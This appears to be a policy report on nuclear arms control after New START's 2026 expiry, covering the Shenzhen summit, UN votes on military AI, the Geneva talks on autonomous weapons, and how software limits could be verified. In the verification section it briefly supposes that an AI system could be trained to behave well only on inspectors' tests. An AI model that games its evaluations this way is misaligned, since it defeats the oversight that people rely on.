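On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, if the United States did the same. When asked about the offer on 5 October, Trump said, "Sounds like a good idea to me." But the day before the treaty expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry said it had received no formal response.

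Over the winter, the Trump administration was inconsistent about whether arms control required China. In a *New York Times* interview on 7 January, Trump said it would be appropriate to include China but that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese", according to the Arms Control Association. Four weeks later, Rubio called arms control impossible without China. On 5 February, Trump wrote that American and Russian experts should work on a new and better treaty instead of extending the old one.

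Russia also sent mixed messages. It declared on 4 February that it was no longer bound by the limits, but a week later Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep observing them as long as the United States did. He said he had reason to think Washington was in no hurry to exceed them.

Those reasons may have included the talks in Abu Dhabi, where the two sides reportedly discussed keeping to the limits for six months. Peskov confirmed the discussion, but when Trump's spokeswoman, Karoline Leavitt, was asked whether the two governments had agreed to keep the old terms while they negotiated, she said, "Not to my knowledge." Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement and that the decision was still the president's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

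Neither country has visibly exceeded the caps since then, so Trump's silence has not yet done obvious military harm. But it set back diplomacy, because a formal acceptance would have given negotiators a deadline of 5 February 2027 and a reason to start work. Ten of the twelve months that Putin offered have now passed without negotiations.

### Military contacts and meetings in Geneva

On 5 February the United States and Russia announced one result of the Abu Dhabi talks, that they would resume high-level contacts between their armed forces. Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends* also reported Peskov as saying that both governments saw a need to begin nuclear negotiations as soon as possible.

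Military contacts can help to prevent an accident whether or not diplomats are making progress. They have not led to negotiations on weapons.

Separately, diplomats tried to start talks on weapons. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US meeting Russian and Chinese delegations for nuclear arms control talks*, reported for Reuters that American officials met a Russian delegation in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet a Chinese one the next day. It was unclear whether the meeting with China would involve formal negotiations. The Russian and Chinese missions did not immediately comment.

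AFP's *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue* (2026) adds that the United States had already held preparatory meetings with each country in Washington. An American official called the Geneva sessions "a little bit more substantive". The official said the next logical step was to bring in Britain and France, though the United States would consider other formats.

Both news agencies quoted an unnamed senior State Department official in Geneva, so their reports are not independent evidence of how well the meetings went. Neither report mentions AI or any specific measure to reduce nuclear risks. The meetings show that the administration was looking for a way to start broader talks, but they don't show that Russia or China had agreed to any.

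The proposed group of five already existed. Its members have held a dialogue since 2010, and their experts met in Cairo in December 2025. The dialogue has not produced any limits on weapons.

Seven months after Geneva, Russia seemed to be growing impatient. On 28 September, Peskov said that talks on replacing New START should have begun "yesterday" because they would need long and meticulous work by experts (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

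Peskov was right about the time required, but Russia had refused talks in 2024, when the treaty had two years left, and it also wanted any new agreement to include Britain and France. The two governments have rarely wanted to negotiate at the same time. Moscow declined Washington's offer of talks in 2023, and Washington did not answer an offer Moscow made in 2025.

### Preparing for Shenzhen

Trump, Putin and Xi arranged to meet on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, southern China. Five days beforehand, Reuters' *Trump to Hold Trilateral Summit with Xi and Putin at APEC Conference* (2026) said the discussion would probably focus on developing an ambitious nuclear arms control pact.

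Officials preparing the meeting apparently had a smaller goal. On 11 November the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three governments were discussing a commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. They had spent weeks trying to agree on an agenda.

The negotiators concentrated on guardrails for AI in nuclear command because two other topics had largely dropped off the agenda, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). China thought Russia and the United States should discuss the war in Ukraine directly, and it regarded North Korea's nuclear weapons as a matter for Washington and Pyongyang.

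Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) summarised the same report and described the goal of the talks as an agreement on controlling such uses of AI. It added that, according to Peskov, Moscow was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but China did not want it on the agenda.

Supporters of small agreements had predicted this kind of bargain. Three governments that could not agree on warheads or wars turned to a subject on which they had already made similar statements. But all accounts of the negotiation trace back to one newspaper's unnamed sources, and none describes a draft text.

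### What the leaders agreed

The three presidents met for 80 minutes. Trump opened by saying that their countries were "uniquely positioned" to reduce the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use. Xi repeated China's view that the world should eventually abolish nuclear weapons.

The leaders then released a short four-point declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces in full. The first three points are about reforming the United Nations, producing more refined fuel, and limiting the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest.

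In the fourth point, the leaders repeated an old statement that nobody can win a nuclear war and no country should ever fight one. They also promised that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They named no officials, set no date and did not list the risks they had in mind. The declaration does not mention AI.

None of the three governments has explained what happened to the proposed commitment on AI. The newspaper's sources may have exaggerated how far the talks had got, the negotiators may have run out of time, or one of the governments may have objected.

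At a press conference afterwards, Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, Reuters reported.

The sentence about nuclear war has a poor record as a restraint. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in 1985. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated it on 3 January 2022, and less than eight weeks later Putin invaded Ukraine and ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto special alert. In the Arms Control Association's December journal, Kimball called the Shenzhen promise useful but far too little, and pointed out that the 2022 statement was stronger because it mentioned disarmament and the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

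A dialogue between the United States, Russia and China would still be new, since China has refused to discuss arms reductions in three-way talks. The promise covers risks, not reductions, which is probably why Beijing could accept it.

### After the summit

Trump and Xi reached an understanding on AI, but without Putin. On 20 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both leaders thought people should always take part in military decisions involving superintelligence, which the administration calls "SI". He said such systems "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026).

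This understanding is broader than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but vaguer. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), Bessent did not define a major action, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Russia's absence matters because the three governments had reportedly been working on a joint commitment only days earlier. Moscow may have been the obstacle, since Washington and Beijing were able to agree on wording. It is equally possible that Trump and Xi had been pursuing a separate agreement all along, to continue the work their governments began when they arranged an incident channel in September.

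The promised nuclear dialogue has made no visible progress. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would stay in touch at working level. On 25 November Putin's foreign policy adviser, Yuri Ushakov, said diplomats would continue the work but nobody had scheduled three-way consultations on nuclear risks. He added that the foreign ministries could arrange them on their own (Life.ru, *Ушаков*, 2026). Ryabkov had already said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks.

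There are small signs that China's position may be less fixed than before. In the comments he released for the summit, Xi did not repeat the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. That morning, Trump told Fox News that Beijing would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. That would leave about 1,700 warheads in the American stockpile, almost three times as many as China has. That demand would be much easier to meet than cutting to China's level, but the only evidence for it is Trump's paraphrase, and he immediately said that such a cut would be hard for him.

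The dialogue could begin with missile launch notices, which have worked between Washington and Moscow since 1988. Russia and China have had a similar agreement since 2009. The United States and China have no such standing agreement, although Beijing warned Washington before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A permanent arrangement would give all three countries the same basic protection against misreading a test, without requiring them to agree on how many warheads each may keep.

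## Can limits on military AI be agreed and checked?

The Shenzhen declaration did not mention AI, but the United States and Russia had already shown which limits on military AI they would refuse in votes at the United Nations and talks in Geneva. Both have rejected most texts that other governments proposed, though each promises to keep people in charge of its own nuclear weapons. If they agreed on limits, each would need a way to check the other's compliance, and software is much harder to inspect than missiles.

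### Votes at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind anyone. They are still useful evidence, because governments vote in public and often explain their votes.

| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee vote, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | For | Against |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against |
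| Human control of nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |

The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024. They wanted governments to consider the risks and benefits, and the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The full Assembly adopted it that December.

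A second resolution in 2025 did little more than arrange three days of informal talks, but this time the United States voted no as well. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The talks themselves would not control anything, so the Americans were objecting to what might follow. The American position changed after Trump returned to office, and another president could change it back.

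Russia has been more consistent. In 2024 it told the UN that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions on autonomous weapons and that an existing group of experts in Geneva was the best place to discuss the subject.

In a 2025 resolution proposed by Mexico, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (80/23), UN General Assembly member states demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming this and to tell other governments how they carry them out, as far as security allows.

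No nuclear-armed state voted for the UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to RSIS, a graduate school of international studies in Singapore, Russia said it was premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France said the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command.

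The Western complaint is accurate, because the resolution mentions benefits only for nuclear disarmament, such as better ways to verify it. Switzerland made a similar criticism but voted yes, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Russia's reason is less convincing. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises already have their own forum, and Messmer found that Russia had shown little interest in discussing new technology there.

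Russia does want the UN to discuss civilian AI. In November 2026 another UN committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian resolution on governing AI. Коммерсантъ reported that the text excluded military uses. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Washington and Moscow therefore voted together on military AI for different reasons. The Trump administration distrusts international control of AI in general, while Russia mainly wants to keep the UN away from its weapons.

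### Promises about nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi promised in November 2024 to keep human control over the decision itself. The votes against resolution 80/23 therefore do not mean that the nuclear powers want computers to launch their missiles.

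The 2022 promise covers more, because "informing" a decision includes detecting an attack and assessing it.

In resolution 80/23, the Assembly took note of the American-Chinese promise and the British-French one but cited nothing from Russia. Russia has come closest to the other four powers' position in its 2026 NPT report, which refers to the "decisive role" of human judgement but does not specify who has to act, or when.

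Washington and Moscow accept human control over nuclear weapons when they choose the wording, but not when countries without nuclear weapons do. They may be worried about follow-up, since Resolution 80/23 asked them to explain how they put the principle into practice and the General Assembly put the subject on its 2026 agenda. In early December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. None of the nuclear powers attended the meeting, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

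### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, have come closer to producing binding rules. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The *Washington Post* later revealed that American and Russian diplomats had made large changes to the text on the last day. Tan (2026) summarised the *Post*'s findings for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The two delegations removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider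 ethics, and that a person review targets identified by AI before an attack. Each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

Kozyulin, the researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, defended the changes by saying they kept the text close to the existing laws of war. That could explain why the diplomats removed the passage on ethics, but it is a poor reason to remove the passage on predictability, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot be sure of obeying those laws.

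The American changes are also odd because the Pentagon's own 2023 directive contains several similar requirements. In June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but it had not published a new version by late September. American diplomats may have wanted to avoid making an international promise that the new rules would contradict.

The convention's members met again in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that proposal was weakened over five days. By Friday, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what the term meant. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, they considered a promise to negotiate an "instrument" that might not be binding.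 Russia still objected to the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. At half past three, the wording was changed from "negotiate" to "elaborate".

Løvold favours a treaty and relied partly on what delegates told him in the corridors, but news agencies reported much the same result. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported two more years of discussion, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said the agreement left open whether any future measures would be binding. The day before, Bessent had said that Trump and Xi did not want superintelligent systems to be autonomous in major military actions. The two positions are compatible, since most of the weapons discussed in Geneva are much simpler than superintelligent systems,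 but they suggest that Washington prefers a loose understanding with one rival over legal rules for everyone.

Most countries still want rules on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on them, compared with 156 in committee a year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These states could write a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. But neither the United States nor Russia joined the landmine treaty, and both would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons.

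### Counting missiles and inspecting software

New START's checks worked because long-range missiles are large, slow to build and individually numbered. Even a side that cheated would have needed weeks or months to load many extra warheads.

Software has none of these features. An engineer can copy a program in seconds, and the copy has no serial number. An update can change what a weapon does without changing how it looks.

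Suppose the two countries banned drones that attack without an operator's approval. A Russian officer shows an American inspector a drone that waits for the operator to press a button. The inspector leaves, and a technician installs software that does not wait. The air force could make the same change to thousands of drones overnight.

The number of drones is a smaller problem than it seems. If a share q of a country's drones carry banned software, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is:

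1 − (1 − q)^n

If one drone in a hundred breaks the rules, inspectors who check about 300 drones have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does, whether the country has a hundred thousand drones or several million. They could do this in a few visits to large depots, but the checks would show only what was on the drones that day.

Digital fingerprints could help a little with checking. A standard formula turns any file into a short string of characters, which changes if even one letter of the file changes. The two governments could approve one version of a program, record its fingerprint, and later check that a weapon still carried the same version. In the war in Ukraine, however, both sides change their drones within weeks, so inspectors would constantly have to approve new versions. A matching fingerprint also cannot prove that the army has no other version ready for wartime.

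Even an inspector who had the whole program might not be able to tell what it would do. Modern image-recognition software consists largely of millions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training. An engineer cannot read them like a list of rules and confirm that the program will never mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. The inspector would have to test the program on many examples, and the other side might have trained it to behave well on those tests.

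### When openness is dangerous

A government that wanted to prove it was keeping an agreement might still have good reason to refuse an inspection. The American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made this central to their explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They point out that two rivals who both build more weapons often end up poorer, with the same balance of power as before. They would do better to agree on that balance and save the money, but governments have seldom managed to do so.

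Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal needs monitoring, which helps each side catch cheating but can also show a rival where to attack. Each government needs to see a minimum amount of the other's forces before it will trust a deal, and can safely show only a limited amount of its own. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, no inspection system will satisfy both, even if both would prefer to arm less.

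They tested the idea on three cases that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

Iraq shows how a government can obstruct inspectors even when it has no banned weapons to hide. UN inspectors needed to visit sites belonging to Saddam Hussein's security services, because those services had helped to conceal weapons. The same services protected Saddam, and American intelligence used the inspections to learn about them. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of the services' buildings. Investigators found after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of banned weapons years earlier, but Saddam had still had reason to fear the inspections.

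The balance between these two effects changed during the Cold War. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet Union refused, calling it spying. It had few weapons that could reach the United States, and good photographs of their bases would have helped an American first strike. By 1972 satellites could count silos without anyone's permission, and both sides had enough submarines and hardened silos to survive an attack. Counting had become easier and much less dangerous, and the first treaties set limits on things that satellites could count.

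Limits on AI in nuclear command would be harder to verify than limits on missiles were in 1955. To prove that an officer must confirm every alarm, the United States might have to show Russian inspectors which signals its warning software treats as a missile, which it ignores, and how long each step takes. Russia could then design an attack that the software would classify as a false alarm. Similarly, someone with a copy of an image-recognition program can search for small changes to a picture that make the program fail.

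The United States has little reason to let Russia inspect American software that searches for mobile missiles. If Russian inspectors learned how the software recognised their launchers, Russian crews could disguise them better. That would be good for strategic stability, because more of Russia's second-strike force would survive an attack, but the United States would lose an advantage it had spent years developing.

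Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to technologies with civilian uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that each inspection exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread in the armed forces and the economy. AI presents both problems. The same language model can help a shop answer customers and help a military staff plan an attack, and inspecting the data centre that runs it could reveal a company's trade secrets as well as the army's plans.

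The theory explains why an inspected agreement would be hard to reach, but it explains less about the two governments' refusals so far. Resolution 80/23 contained no inspections, and even a perfect method of inspecting software would not have answered the objections they raised at the UN. The United States objected to international control and the omission of benefits, and Russia objected to the forum and the timing.

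### What the two sides could check

Arms inspectors have long used methods that confirm one fact without revealing others. New START inspectors counted a missile's warheads while covers concealed the warheads' shape. They could also use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not a nuclear weapon, without opening it.

Procedures around AI might allow something similar. Kimball's firebreaks would keep warning software physically separate from launch equipment. American officers could show Russian visitors a training centre where two people must turn keys to fire a missile and no cable connects the warning computers to the launch controls. The visitors would learn little that helped them attack, but they would have to trust that working command posts matched the training centre. The visit also would not show whether crews would turn their keys whenever a computer instructed them to.

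Test records could show whether an armed force had taken reasonable care. For example, each side could describe in general terms how it had tested its warning software against broken sensors and false data. It could keep the detailed records secret but give the other side their digital fingerprint on the day of the test. If an accident later led to a dispute, it could release the records, and the other side could confirm that nobody had rewritten them. But the fingerprint would not show whether the tests had been demanding or whether the records were false from the start. Armed forces would also be reluctant to report failures, since that is the information an enemy would most want.

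Hardware offers stronger evidence about very large AI systems. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes that specialised chips in data centres occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. A company that secretly trained a forbidden model on thousands of chips would have to hide the evidence on nearly all of them.

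This method would reveal much more about the United States than about Russia, because the largest data centres are American and Russia relies more on borrowed models and small drone processors. Russia might also distrust monitoring equipment inside American-designed chips. Even if it trusted the equipment, the fingerprints could prove how a company had trained a model but not what the Pentagon did with it afterwards.

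Agreements about behaviour avoid many of these problems. The Incidents at Sea Agreement has worked without inspections because a captain can see when another ship comes too close. The United States and Russia could extend it to uncrewed ships and aircraft, and promise to keep armed drones away from each other's warning radars and missile submarines. A radar crew would notice a drone that came too close, whether a person or a program was flying it. A submarine crew might not detect a small underwater drone, so the promise about submarines would be harder to check.

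The two governments could also limit the equipment that makes military AI dangerous to a second-strike force. Tracking mobile launchers takes many radar satellites, and stopping the surviving missiles takes interceptors. Each side can count the other's satellites from the ground, although telling an interceptor from other spacecraft would probably require inspections before launch. These limits would fit Ryabkov's preference for counting launchers and delivery vehicles, but they would also restrict Golden Dome, so the United States would want something substantial in return.

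### Promises without inspections

Some agreements work without much checking because governments have little to gain by breaking them. In 1995 the members of the Geneva convention banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban did not provide for inspections, but governments have largely kept to it. Armies had few such lasers at the time and plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier.

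The 1972 ban on biological weapons also lacked inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale. Soviet leaders thought the weapons might be valuable and suspected that the United States was secretly developing them. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had continued for years after the treaty took effect.

A ban on autonomous drones would be closer to the biological weapons case. Software that gets a drone past jamming gives an immediate advantage, so both Russian and Ukrainian units would be tempted to break an unverified ban from the first day.

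A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is closer to the laser ban, at least in peacetime. A president who lets a computer decide gives up personal power and saves only a few minutes. Washington and Moscow could therefore make the pledge without inspecting each other's computers, since each would probably keep it out of self-interest.

That self-interest could weaken in a crisis if leaders feared dying before they could order retaliation. They might then switch to automation, and the other side would probably not see it. The pledge would be safer if both governments were confident that their leaders, or successors with authority to act, could survive and reach their forces. Better communications and clear rules of succession would help, and each country can improve its own without the other's agreement.
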